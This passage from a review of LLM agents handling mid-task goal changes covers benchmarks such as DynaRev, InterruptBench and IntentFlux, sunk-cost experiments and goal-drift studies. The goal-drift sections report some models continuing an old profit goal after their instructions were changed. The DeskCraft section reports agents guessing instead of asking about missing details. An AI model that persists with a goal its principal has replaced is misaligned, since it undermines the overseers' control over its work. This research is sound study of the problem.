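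LLM agents also do worse if they plan too often. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, in Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game, and in a search for a route through a partly hidden network. They prompted the model either never to plan or to make a new plan at fixed intervals, the shortest being every step. An intermediate frequency worked best in both environments.

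Paglieri and colleagues suggest that an agent should plan when the expected improvement outweighs the tokens and time used and the instability caused. Instability is the damage from repeatedly changing course, such as abandoning one subgoal for another and then returning to the first. They don't measure instability directly, but use backtracking in the network task as a sign of it. They also trained a smaller model to decide when to plan. After reinforcement learning, it could follow plans written by people and achieve more than it did alone, including finding diamonds in Crafter.

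The task stayed the same in all these experiments. Holes appeared and vanished in Tileworld, but the agent's aim was always to score points. The results show that constant reconsideration can be harmful when new options appear, but they don't support delaying reconsideration when a principal has changed the instructions.

They may be more relevant when the principal keeps changing the same detail. Tewari gives a simple case with two periods, in which a revision costs κ and an outdated plan costs θ in each period until the agent revises it. If *p* is the chance of another change after the first period, the agent should leave the plan alone when

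θ ≤ κ/(2 – *p*).

Suppose revising the plan costs 100 euros and two periods remain. If no further change is possible, the agent should accept a loss of up to 50 euros per period, because revising now would prevent the loss in both periods. If another change is certain, the agent should accept a loss of up to 100 euros per period, because it would soon have to revise the plan again.

This makes sense for a lunch that starts half an hour earlier than the user would like, but not for a lunch in the wrong city. If the user seems undecided between Porto and Braga, the agent should still immediately stop ordering things in Lisbon. It can wait to buy new tickets, because another change would probably make those useless too.

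### When to ask the principal

Tewari also considers when an agent should inspect the damage before choosing a method. Inspection is useful only if some finding would change the choice. In the 12-action example with σ at 0, suppose the depth is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Repair is 12 units better than replanning at the lower depth and 12 units worse at the higher one. An agent that knew the depth would do 6 units better on average than one that always replanned, so inspection is worthwhile if it takes less than 6 units. If the only possible depths were 0.6 and 0.8, the agent should replan without inspecting, because replanning is better at both.

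Questions to the principal can be valued in the same way. Tewari treats escalation to a person as an alternative to pursuing the goal, but an agent can also ask a question and carry on once it has the answer. Suppose the flights are non-refundable and the agent doesn't know whether the user would accept six extra hours of train travel per guest. It thinks there is a 25% chance that the user would object strongly enough to pay 2,000 euros to avoid it. The table treats that objection as a cost, in euros:

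| | User accepts trains (75%) | User objects (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add trains without asking | 840 | 2,840 | 1,340 |
| Buy new flights without asking | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Ask, then choose | 840 | 1,800 | 1,080 |

Asking saves an average of 260 euros compared with adding trains straight away. If the interruption and delay cost less than that, the agent should ask. If the strongest objection it considered plausible was worth only 500 euros, adding trains would be the better choice whatever the answer, so the agent wouldn't need to ask.

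The result depends on the agent's estimate of what the user wants. If the agent is wrongly certain that the user will accept the trains, it will calculate that asking is worth nothing. The principal can guard against this by setting limits in advance, such as requiring the agent to get approval before it spends more than 500 euros extra or cancels something other people rely on.

Such limits also protect the principal's right to decide. An agent might correctly predict that a user would agree to spend another 1,800 euros, but that doesn't authorise it to spend the money. The agent also needs the principal's agreement to abandon the goal or drop one of its requirements, even if it calculates that the goal is no longer worth pursuing.

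The agent should ask the user about the results of the plans, since the user has little reason to care which method produced them. If the fares are non-refundable, the agent could write, "New flights to Porto would cost 1,800 euros. Keeping the Lisbon flights and adding trains would cost 840 euros but take each guest six hours longer. Which do you prefer?" The agent can decide for itself whether to reuse the agenda folder and mention its choice when it reports back.

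## Tests of AI agents whose goals change mid-task

When a user sends "Make it Porto" to an LLM agent, the model usually produces its next action without a separate planner choosing between repair and replanning. The designers of the surrounding software influence that action by choosing the model's input. They can leave the conversation as it is, replace it with a fresh statement of the goal, or close the browser and begin the task again. Several benchmarks test how agents respond to a changed goal, and one of them, DynaRev, directly compares these options.

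### When the goal changes

Test designers have to choose when the simulated user interrupts. In InterruptBench, Zou and colleagues count the actions the agent takes to carry out the initial request in full. They then replay the run, stop it after 60% of those actions, add the user's message, and let the agent continue.

In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues tie each goal revision to a milestone, a stage that every successful attempt at the current goal has to reach, because agents progress at different rates. At the 60% mark, one agent may have a page of search results while another is still looking for the search box. In a flight search, the user might wait until the first results are on the screen and then ask for nonstop flights only. A language model judges from the current page whether the agent has reached the milestone. If the agent tries to finish before the user's messages have all been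 delivered, the software intercepts the attempt and delivers the next message.

Zhang and colleagues found that, on a sample of tasks, agents reached the first milestone 57% of the way through on average, close to the 60% in InterruptBench. But the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points, and even on the same task, the typical gap between the first agent to reach it and the last was 36 points. Two people reviewed 30 of the milestone judgments. One found that 90% came at the right step, and the other found that 77% did.

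Two other benchmarks use a more scripted user. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) simulates customers who work through a list of goals, such as reviewing transactions and then disputing one. The customer moves on after getting help with one goal, after four turns on it, or when the agent asks if there is anything else. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate desktop programs such as the 3D editor Blender. Its user sends a message after a set number of steps, or when the agent asks a question or says it has finished.

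| Benchmark | Tasks with a changing goal | Setting | When the change comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaRev | 181 | Public websites | At a milestone |
| InterruptBench | 165 | Test websites, including a shop and a map | After 60% of the actions |
| AgentChangeBench | 315 | Customer service for a bank, an airline and a shop | When the customer moves to the next goal |
| DeskCraft | 152 | Desktop software | After a set number of steps, a question or a claim to have finished |

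### How often agents meet the revised goal

The 181 DynaRev tasks come from two older benchmarks with fixed goals. Of these tasks, 107 involve finding something on a website, and the other 74 are longer research tasks. The user adds requirements in 76 tasks, replaces one outright in 62, and replaces one only if some condition holds in 43. An average task has about seven requirements, spread over about three messages.

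The agent has 100 steps. Afterwards, a language model checks each requirement against the agent's answer and the pages it visited. The score is the average share of requirements met, and a task counts as solved only if the agent meets all of them. The model also judges whether up to three actions after each revision suit the new goal.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved | Suitable first response | Average steps |
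|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.735 | 42.5% | 69.4% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.698 | 43.1% | 66.8% | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.681 | 36.5% | 68.3% | 43.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.604 | 39.2% | 68.4% | 50.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.598 | 28.2% | 68.8% | 24.9 |

Each of the five models missed at least one requirement in more than half of the tasks. Their ranking is less certain, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also helped construct the tasks, judged the milestones and graded the results. That might favour its own runs, although Gemini still scored higher.

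Agents generally did worse on requirements that came later. GPT-6.1 Sol met 63% of the requirements in the initial request but 28.5% of those in the fourth revision and beyond. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 71% to 40%. Gemini fell from 74% to 69%, with a dip to 57% at the third revision. Some of this decline has little to do with changing goals, because only the longer tasks have a fourth revision, and when an agent doesn't get far enough to receive a revision, that revision's requirements count as unmet.

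The DynaRev results don't show whether replacing a requirement, which involves dropping one as well as adding one, is harder for agents than only adding one. On the website tasks, four of the five models scored lowest when the user replaced a requirement outright, but on the research tasks, all five scored highest on those revisions. Each type of revision has its own set of tasks, so differences in the tasks may explain both patterns.

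A suitable first response turned out to be a weak sign that the agent would meet the revised requirement in the end:

| Model | Requirements met after a suitable response | After an unsuitable one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 68.3% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 60.9% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.7% | 46.5% |

An agent can begin to follow a new requirement but fail to apply it later. In one run, the user allowed a cheaper kind of option if a certain condition held. The agent found that the condition held and identified the cheaper option, but then chose the more expensive one. An agent can also seem to ignore a revision for three actions because it is finishing something else, then address the revision afterwards.

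AgentChangeBench shows a similar gap between noticing a change and acting on it. Rana and colleagues count an agent as having recovered from a change if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%. Yet Claude scored higher on the tasks themselves, with 69.9% to GPT-4o's 59.5%. The task score gives partial credit for making the right tool calls, following the rules and passing on the right information. Gemini 2.5 Flash was well behind on both measures, with 48.6% for recovery and 40.0% for the tasks. These models are more than a year old, so the results are useful mainly for showing a weakness in the recovery measure. An agent that keeps the customer can count as recovered by acknowledging the new goal, even if it does nothing to meet it.

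In one InterruptBench task, the user asks how walking compares with driving to Carnegie Mellon University, and the agent sets up a route from downtown Pittsburgh. The user then says that the trip starts at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the change but leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reports the times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it edits the field and has the site recalculate the route before answering. The agent had to discard the old route because that route depended on the starting point.

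### What a change costs

An agent that fails after the goal changes might have failed even if it had known the final goal from the start, so a success rate of 43.1% doesn't measure how much trouble the changes caused. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues had each agent do 30 tasks twice, once with all the requirements in the first message and once with them arriving in stages. In these tasks, the user only adds requirements.

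Of the 150 pairs of runs, the score was higher with staged requirements in 48, lower in 42 and the same in 60. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Better in stages | Worse in stages | Same | Average change in score | Average change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 11 | 3 | 16 | +0.14 | –2.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 | 9 | 6 | +0.10 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 7 | 14 | –0.01 | +10.0 |
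| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 | 9 | 13 | –0.03 | +7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 14 | 11 | –0.14 | +12.6 |

Zhang and colleagues examined the runs and found that sending messages one at a time can both help and hurt the agent. It divides the task into manageable stages, but it can also make the agent redo work, get stuck in loops on a page, or run out of steps before finishing. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the model, though with 30 tasks a few unusual runs could noticeably shift a model's average.

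The test covers only the mildest kind of goal revision, in which the user adds a requirement and everything the agent was told before still holds. On StreamBench, where each revision contradicted something the agent had already done, agents did clearly better when they knew about the revision from the start.

Zou and colleagues start from a request with a known answer and alter it by leaving out a detail, putting in a mistake, or adding a requirement the user doesn't want. While the agent is working, the user sends a message that restores the original request, so the right answer is the same in every version. The researchers compare these interrupted agents with agents that never receive the message, and score both against the original request.

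The table gives the share of the 165 tasks that agents solved, calculated from the paper's counts. The paper's appendix swaps the labels for two outcomes, so these figures use the definitions in the main text, which match the success rates reported there.

| User's message | Claude Opus 4.5 without it | Claude Opus 4.5 with it | All six models with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing detail | 13% | 55% | 22–55% |
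| Corrects a mistake | 2% | 54% | 18–54% |
| Withdraws a requirement | 30% | 52% | 19–52% |

Agents almost never succeeded if they weren't told about a mistake, but Opus solved 30% of the tasks without being told that a requirement had been withdrawn. Zou and colleagues had tried to make every message necessary for the right answer, and evidently didn't always succeed. This is difficult to do for a withdrawal, because an agent that keeps following the old requirement may still satisfy all the others. A test that checks only the final answer can therefore easily miss that the agent never dropped it.

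The extra effort was mostly small. When the user added a detail, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, compared with runs that never received the message. Token use rose by 38 to about 1,700 per task. When the user withdrew a requirement, all six models used fewer actions, with average reductions of 1.7 to 8.1. Most of the improvement in success came within about ten actions of the message.

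Zou and colleagues infer that successful agents usually build on what they have done instead of starting again. That was the right approach in these tasks because none of the messages invalidated earlier progress.

In a separate test, the initial request contained several gaps and errors, and the user corrected up to three of them in separate messages. Opus solved 5% of the tasks with no messages and 42% with three. Each message also gave the agent more of the information it needed, so the gain is less impressive than it may appear. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop amounts to one task out of 165.

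They also claim that weaker models do worse when interrupted later, because they have more outdated work to correct. That is plausible, but the data look unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 have identical results on all five websites at three of the four interruption points, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Opus, whose results don't duplicate another model's, solved 47% of the tasks when interrupted a fifth of the way through and 57% when interrupted four fifths of the way through.

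On DeskCraft, GPT-5.4 solved 31.6% of the fixed-goal tasks and 27.6% of the interactive ones, and Kimi K2.6 solved 33.8% and 25.7%. These differences can't be used to estimate how much a goal change lowers the success rate, because Wang and colleagues built the interactive tasks from the more complex workflows, so those tasks might have been harder even with a fixed goal.

### Continue, replan or restart

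Zhang and colleagues also varied what happens to the agent when a revision arrives. They could leave its instructions as a growing list of messages or have a language model rewrite them as one complete request. They could keep or clear the history of what the agent had seen and done. And they could leave the browser where it was or reset it. They tried six combinations with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| What happens at each revision | Closest method | Score | Steps | Tokens |
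|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with everything kept | Plan repair | 0.647 | 50.3 | 806,700 |
| Rewrite the instructions | Plan repair with the goal restated | 0.718 | 44.9 | 658,800 |
| Clear the history | Replanning | 0.648 | 53.6 | 667,200 |
| Clear the history and rewrite the instructions | Replanning with the goal restated | 0.663 | 52.8 | 673,400 |
| Clear the history and reset the browser | Restart | 0.586 | 59.7 | 691,700 |
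| Clear the history, reset the browser and rewrite the instructions | Restart with the goal restated | 0.525 | 61.5 | 843,600 |

The match with the planning methods is loose. An agent that keeps its history can consult its old plan, but it doesn't have to and might plan from scratch instead. The fourth row is closest to what a classical replanner receives.

Restarting did worst, averaging 0.56 across its two rows, compared with 0.66 for the two replanning rows. The pairs differ only in whether the browser kept the searches and filters already in place, so keeping them evidently helped.

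Clearing the agent's history made almost no difference to the score if the browser stayed as it was. The agent could still see which page it was on and what it had filtered for. But it took about three more steps, perhaps because it tried some things again.

The best result came from rewriting the instructions and keeping everything else. In the ordinary setup, the agent sees every message so far under a heading that labels them all as active, and its prompt includes the line "Follow ALL current instructions". The list marks changes and conditions, but the agent has to work out at every step which older requirements still apply. The model that rewrites the instructions does this once. It is instructed to replace only what conflicts with the change, leave conditions for the agent to check, and write the request as though nothing had changed.

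Part of the benefit may therefore come from fixing an awkward prompt, but anyone who builds an agent can easily try the change. After the message about Porto, the agent would read "Arrange a meeting in Porto for 12 people" and the dates, and its history would still include the Lisbon bookings.

The smaller differences in the table are hard to trust. Rewriting raised the score by 0.071 when the agent kept its history and by 0.015 when it lost its history, but lowered the score by 0.061 when the browser was reset as well. There is no obvious reason why a clearer request should harm an agent that is starting afresh, so chance may account for differences of about this size, including the 0.061 gap between continuing and restarting with the original instructions. Zhang and colleagues used one model on a subset of the tasks, and their main text doesn't give the size of that subset or margins of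 error for the scores.

Whether an agent solves a task can depend partly on luck. In DeskCraft, Wang and colleagues ran Kimi K2.6 up to six times on a sample of their interactive tasks. It solved 27.0% of them with one attempt and 38.8% at least once in six attempts. The share it solved every time fell as the number of attempts grew.

The step limit also put restarting at a disadvantage. All six strategies had 100 steps for the whole task, including those before each revision, and the browser was reset every time the user changed something. An agent that had used 40 steps before the first revision had only 60 left to redo everything, and the next revision could undo that work too. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent repeated its work after a reset until it ran out of steps. But the average restarted run used about 60 steps, so the limit can't explain every failure. Restarting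 came out slightly ahead on StreamBench, where the tasks were much shorter.

Above all, these tasks left the agent with little to undo. Its completed actions were mostly searches, filters and opened pages, and it could remove an unwanted filter with a click or two. A browser reset wouldn't undo bookings and emails like those in the Lisbon case. Clearing the history would also be riskier in that case, because the current page might not show the bookings and emails. The agent would need a separate list of them.

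### Repeated work and unasked questions

An agent that doesn't restart can still waste completed work by repeating it. Rana and colleagues measured this as the share of redundant tool calls. They counted a call as redundant if it exactly repeated another within three turns, or if the agent called the same function more than twice in a batch.

| Tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
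|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 13.5% | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| Shop | 89.1% | 65.4% | 66.5% |

Rana and colleagues attribute the remarkably high shop figures to agents that looked up the same information again in neighbouring turns. The second half of the definition may also raise the figures, since an agent that looks up three different orders for one customer could exceed the limit without repeating anything. The measure would be more useful for judging salvage if it counted exact repeats separately, because only they show that the agent failed to use a result it already had. Even an exact repeat is sometimes sensible, for instance to check a price that may have changed.

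In AgentChangeBench, a new goal usually follows an old one without conflicting with it, so agents rarely have a reason to reconsider what they have done. One banking task comes close to a conflict. The customer asks the agent to unlock a card, then reports an unauthorised charge on the account. The scoring rewards the agent for unlocking the card and explaining how to dispute the charge. It doesn't check whether the card should stay unlocked, although an unauthorised charge is a good reason to lock it again.

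DeskCraft includes more disruptive changes. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 across different kinds of interaction. Both did best when the user gave a specific correction, and worse when the user interrupted mid-workflow. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are better at small, local edits than at keeping track of a half-finished task and repairing the plan. Timing may also contribute, because interruptions come after a set number of steps, regardless of what the agent is doing.

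Both models did worst on tasks where the request left out something important and the agent had to ask for it. They could ask the user at any time, and Kimi's prompt for these tasks included an instruction to ask if the request was ambiguous, but both models usually guessed. The prompt also required Kimi to handle any change by continuing "from the current desktop state", which gave it little opportunity to suggest starting over.

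This reluctance matters more when a guess costs money. An agent that behaved like these two would probably choose between the trains and the new flights to Porto without asking the user, who would find out only after the purchase.

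## How salvaged work keeps an agent on the old goal

Suppose the user moved the meeting from Lisbon to Porto because several guests had complained about the long journey. The agent keeps the flights to Lisbon, adds trains to Porto, and correctly reports that everyone will arrive on the right dates. This follows the wording of the request and wastes no tickets, but it defeats the purpose of the move, because each guest now travels three hours longer each way than under the original plan.

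Keeping the flights isn't always a mistake, since the trains can be the cheaper option. But an agent can also keep them for bad reasons:

| Mechanism | Why the agent keeps the flights | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It searches near the old plan | Adding trains is the first change it finds that gets everyone to Porto | A plan made without the old one is better |
| It counts past spending | Cancelling would "waste" the 1,800 euros | Its choice depends on what the old tickets cost, even when future costs stay the same |
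| Stale intent stays in its context | An early note in the transcript says that everyone should fly to Lisbon | Its choice changes when someone deletes the note |
| A subgoal outlives its goal | "Get 12 people to Lisbon" is still on its task list | It can't connect the task to anything the user still wants |

Some results from StreamBench suggest that salvage is riskier when a requirement changes or disappears than when the user only adds one. Zhai and colleagues broke down their quality scores by the kind of revision:

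| Revision | Know it from the start | Revision Absorber | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a requirement | 3.94 | 3.60 | 3.34 |
| Replaces a requirement | 3.68 | 2.93 | 3.08 |
| Tightens a requirement | 3.33 | 2.72 | 2.93 |
| Withdraws a requirement | 4.94 | 2.94 | 3.46 |
| Changes the order of work | 3.50 | 3.11 | 3.22 |

The Revision Absorber, which keeps most of the completed work, did better than restarting only when the revision added something. When the revision withdrew something, it scored half a point less than restarting and two points less than an agent that knew about the withdrawal from the start. Each method had 144 runs in the main experiment, or about 29 for each kind of revision if they were equally common, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The scores also don't show which mechanism was responsible.

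### Stopping at the first plan that fits the wording

RESA would choose the trains because they require one fewer change than new flights, and LPG-adapt might well stop at that plan too. Neither would then look for a shorter journey, because the goal they received includes the city and the dates but not the reason for the move.

A replanner can make the same mistake. If the fares are non-refundable and it minimises cost, it will also choose the trains, because journey time isn't in its goal either. If the fares are refundable, however, new flights are both cheaper and faster, so a replanner that minimises cost would choose them, while a repairer that stops at the first valid plan could still choose the trains.

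Adding the reason to the goal fixes both cases. If the goal includes "nobody's journey is longer than it would have been to Lisbon", the train plan is invalid, however close it is to the old one. But the agent has to know the reason to add it, and people often leave it out. "Make it Porto" could equally mean that the user has found a free room there, in which case the trains may be fine.

### Counting money already spent

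People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Economists call this the sunk-cost fallacy, and organisational researchers call the resulting behaviour escalation of commitment. Experiments on whether language models do the same have had mixed results.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini an exercise that researchers first used on people in the 1970s. Either the model or a predecessor invests 10 million dollars in one of two company divisions. The model then learns how that division did over the next five years and divides another 20 million between the two. People tend to give the most to a failing division when they chose it themselves. o4-mini cut its losses instead, slightly more sharply when the original choice was its own. After bad results, it gave an average of 4.65 million to a division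 it had chosen and 5.18 million to one a predecessor had chosen. After good results, it gave the chosen division about 14 million in both cases.

The results changed when the model shared the decision with another copy or was given a personal stake in it. Two copies that decided as equals kept backing the failing division in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. These figures may be unreliable, because the average allocations that Barkett and colleagues report for the two groups are inconsistent with their overall average. In another test, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. But the prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division, which is a reason to fund it regardless of past spending. The test had no comparison group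 without these pressures.

Other tests give conflicting results on whether models persist too long. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers tested 12 combinations of subject matter, persona and whether the prompt named the effect. The measured effect was zero in nine of them and no larger than a single response could produce in the others. By contrast, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was more reluctant than people to abandon a goal in a game about filling nets. It chose as well as they did after switching, but it persisted too long and filled fewer nets on average.

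An agent that persists too long isn't necessarily weighing the effort it has already put in. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tried to separate the possible causes. To answer each of their questions about fictional people and events, an agent had to follow a trail of four documents. Before the agent started, they put ten search steps into its history. In one version, the steps followed a trail that led nowhere, and in the other, they turned up irrelevant documents. The two histories had the same structure and almost the same length. They counted an agent as having switched strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the useful trail.

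Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next switched 23.5% of the time after the dead end and 87% of the time after the irrelevant searches. For the other seven, the difference ranged from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 5 it was 15. The two histories were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference.

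Xiao and Yu also told agents that the same earlier work was either their own or another assistant's, and detected no difference in any model. People are more likely to escalate their commitment when they were responsible for the first decision. The lack of this effect in agents suggests that they were continuing a pattern in their context rather than protecting an investment.

The goal stayed the same in each of these experiments. The investors always had to judge future earnings, the players always had to fill nets, and the search question never changed. These experiments test whether an agent sticks with a failing method, not whether it sticks with a goal after the principal has dropped it.

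### Withdrawn requirements that stay in the context

When a planner receives a new goal, it no longer has the old one, but an LLM agent's context usually still contains the old request and any conclusions the agent drew from it. For example, the agent may have noted "nothing suitable near the station" after searching for rooms under a price limit that the user has since dropped. If the agent forgets the limit but keeps the note, it will still pass over the rooms near the station that the limit ruled out.

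Zhang and colleagues built IntentFlux to measure this kind of failure. They start with a task that has a known answer, such as a programming problem or a database query, and spread it over a conversation. A simulated user gives details and adds requirements, then later replaces some of the details and withdraws some of the requirements. The researchers include a withdrawn requirement only if following it would change the grade.

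The table shows how often eight models got full marks on 125 tasks:

| Model | Stated once | Few revisions | More revisions | Many revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 38% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 32% | 26% |
| GLM 5.2 | 58% | 37% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 26% | 22% |
| HY3 | 59% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
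| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59% | 29% | 24% | 23% |

The models were better at the original tasks than the "Stated once" column suggests. Of the 125 tasks, 42 ask for a summary or a description of data and are graded on a scale where full marks are very rare. A model that solved every other task but got full marks on none of these would score only 66%.

More revisions also make a conversation longer, and long conversations can hurt performance even if nothing changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a control with Qwen3.5-122B. The simulated user gave the final request in the first message, then repeatedly confirmed that nothing had changed, until the conversation had as many turns as the one with revisions. The model's average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the long conversation without revisions and 0.469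 in the one with them.

The effect varied by subject. On one set of programming problems, the model got everything right in the control and 40% right with revisions. On maths problems, it scored 0.667 both in the control and with revisions, down from 0.952 with a single message, so length alone could explain that loss.

Some of the remaining loss has causes other than stale intent. In the revised conversation, the agent also has to assemble the request from many messages, while in the control it gets the complete request at the start. When Zhang and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that agents often correctly left out requirements the user had deleted. In function-calling tasks, a common error was to put a new value in the wrong place.

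The agents in these tests also had nothing to salvage, since they produced one answer after the conversation ended. In a smaller test with 100 delivery, shopping and travel tasks, Qwen3.5-122B could act through tools. It scored an average of 0.697 when it had the final request from the start and 0.594 after revisions. It fully completed 19% of tasks either way, so the drop came from lower scores on the tasks it didn't fully complete.

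Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, isolates the effect of withdrawn requirements more cleanly. The user asks a model to include several extra, empty functions in a program, then withdraws the request for one of them. A checker then looks for that function in the final code. The small model qwen3-8b included the withdrawn function 1.1% of the time when there were two extra functions, 23.8% with five, and 40.3% with eight. Sometimes the model wrote a comment directly above the function saying that it had removed the function.

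Two stronger models never made this mistake in about 600 attempts each. Strong models probably still lost so much on IntentFlux because reconstructing a whole request is much harder than leaving out one named function. Here, as in most of IntentFlux, the models had no finished work when the requirement changed, because they wrote the program only at the end.

An assumption can also affect what an agent searches for. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu added a wrong guess to the user's question, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure". Accuracy fell by 42 and 43.5 points in two versions of GPT-5.6, mainly because the models found less of the evidence against the guess. Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The user never withdrew the guess, so the experiment didn't involve a goal change. Still, a conclusion left over from an old goal could affect an agent's searches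 in the same way.

### Keeping a list of what still applies

To reduce the problem, Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, which keeps a list of the requirements still in force. After each user message, a second model updates the list. It deletes whatever the user has cancelled and any conclusion that depended on it, so "nothing suitable near the station" would be deleted along with the price limit. The agent receives the list just before it answers, alongside the full conversation.

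They tested it on the same 125 tasks with a medium number of revisions, again using Qwen3.5-122B. These runs are separate from the length comparison, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with the 0.469 above.

| What the agent receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation with older parts summarised | 0.354 |
| The conversation compacted in two stages | 0.392 |
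| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true list | 0.549 |
| The final request only | 0.778 |

Summarising and compacting made little difference, perhaps because a shorter record can still contain both the old value and the new one. StateForge's list helped, and the true list helped more, so mistakes in StateForge's list account for some of the remaining loss. But even with the true list, the agent did much worse than when it saw only the final request, apparently because the old messages still interfered.

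It's unclear whether the structured list is better than an ordinary recap. In a rerun, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with recaps that used as many model calls and tokens. One recap scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A poor list can also do harm, as the score fell to 0.156 when a model with only 2 billion parameters maintained the list.

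### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

Agents usually reach a goal through subgoals, such as getting 12 people to Lisbon. An agent that stores a subgoal without its reason can't tell when to drop it.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, formalized when an agent can drop a goal. In their logic, an agent with a persistent goal *p* believes that *p* isn't true yet, wants it to become true, and keeps the goal at least until it believes that *p* has come true or never can. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent "fanatically committed". If "the guests are in Lisbon" is a persistent goal, the message about Porto gives the agent no grounds to drop it, because the guests aren't in Lisbon yet and could still get there.

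Cohen and Levesque therefore also define commitments that depend on a reason, *q*. An agent can drop a goal of this kind once it believes that the goal is achieved, that it is impossible, or that its reason no longer holds:

Bel(*p*) ∨ Bel(□¬*p*) ∨ Bel(¬*q*)

Bel means that the agent believes what is in the brackets, and □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. If the reason for getting the guests to Lisbon is that the meeting is there, the user's message makes *q* false and the agent can drop the subgoal.

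This condition permits the agent to drop the subgoal but doesn't require it to. It was meant to keep agents from giving up too early, so an agent that keeps pursuing a subgoal after the reason for it is gone doesn't violate the condition. To prevent stale intent, designers have to add a rule that the agent must either drop the subgoal or find a new reason for it.

Whether the agent keeps a salvaged step also depends on which reason it records. If *q* is "the meeting is in Lisbon", the agent can drop the flights as soon as the meeting moves, even if the guests could usefully travel on from Lisbon. If *q* is "the guests have to get to Portugal", the agent will keep the flights after a move to Porto but not after a move to Madrid. If *q* is "the user asked for flights to Lisbon", *q* will never become false, because the user did ask for them. PRIAR's causal links avoid that last problem by connecting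 each step to a condition that the plan needs.

Experiments on goal drift, in which an agent moves away from the goal it was given, offer some evidence on whether LLM agents drop subgoals in time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated share portfolio. Their lasting goal was to reduce emissions, but their instructions were to maximise profit first, until they met a set target. After that, they had to buy low-emission shares and sell the high-emission ones they already held.

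Arike and colleagues scored wrong purchases separately from failures to sell, and failures to sell were consistently the larger problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no wrong purchases, but the longer it had spent pursuing profit, the more of its old shares it left unsold, even though the instructions explicitly told it to sell them. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it books a room in Porto and forgets to cancel the one in Lisbon.

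To look for a cause, the researchers replaced the history of the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive.

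In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and swapped the two goals, so the agents had to reduce emissions first and then maximise profit. Most models recognised when to switch. In a harder version, the models took over a portfolio and a long history from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. Most then put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

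In both of these tests, the original instructions announced the switch in advance, so the principal never changed the goal. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues did change it. They let a model maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to tell it to minimise emissions and let it continue for ten more. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old one, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched.

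The risk is probably lower in a case like the move to Porto than these failures suggest, because "Make it Porto" is much harder to miss than the change Menon and colleagues made. They edited the instructions at the start of the context without sending a message about it, so the only sign of the change was that the instructions no longer matched the model's history. Simulated news and emails also urged the model to keep pursuing profit.

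### Dropping requirements that still hold

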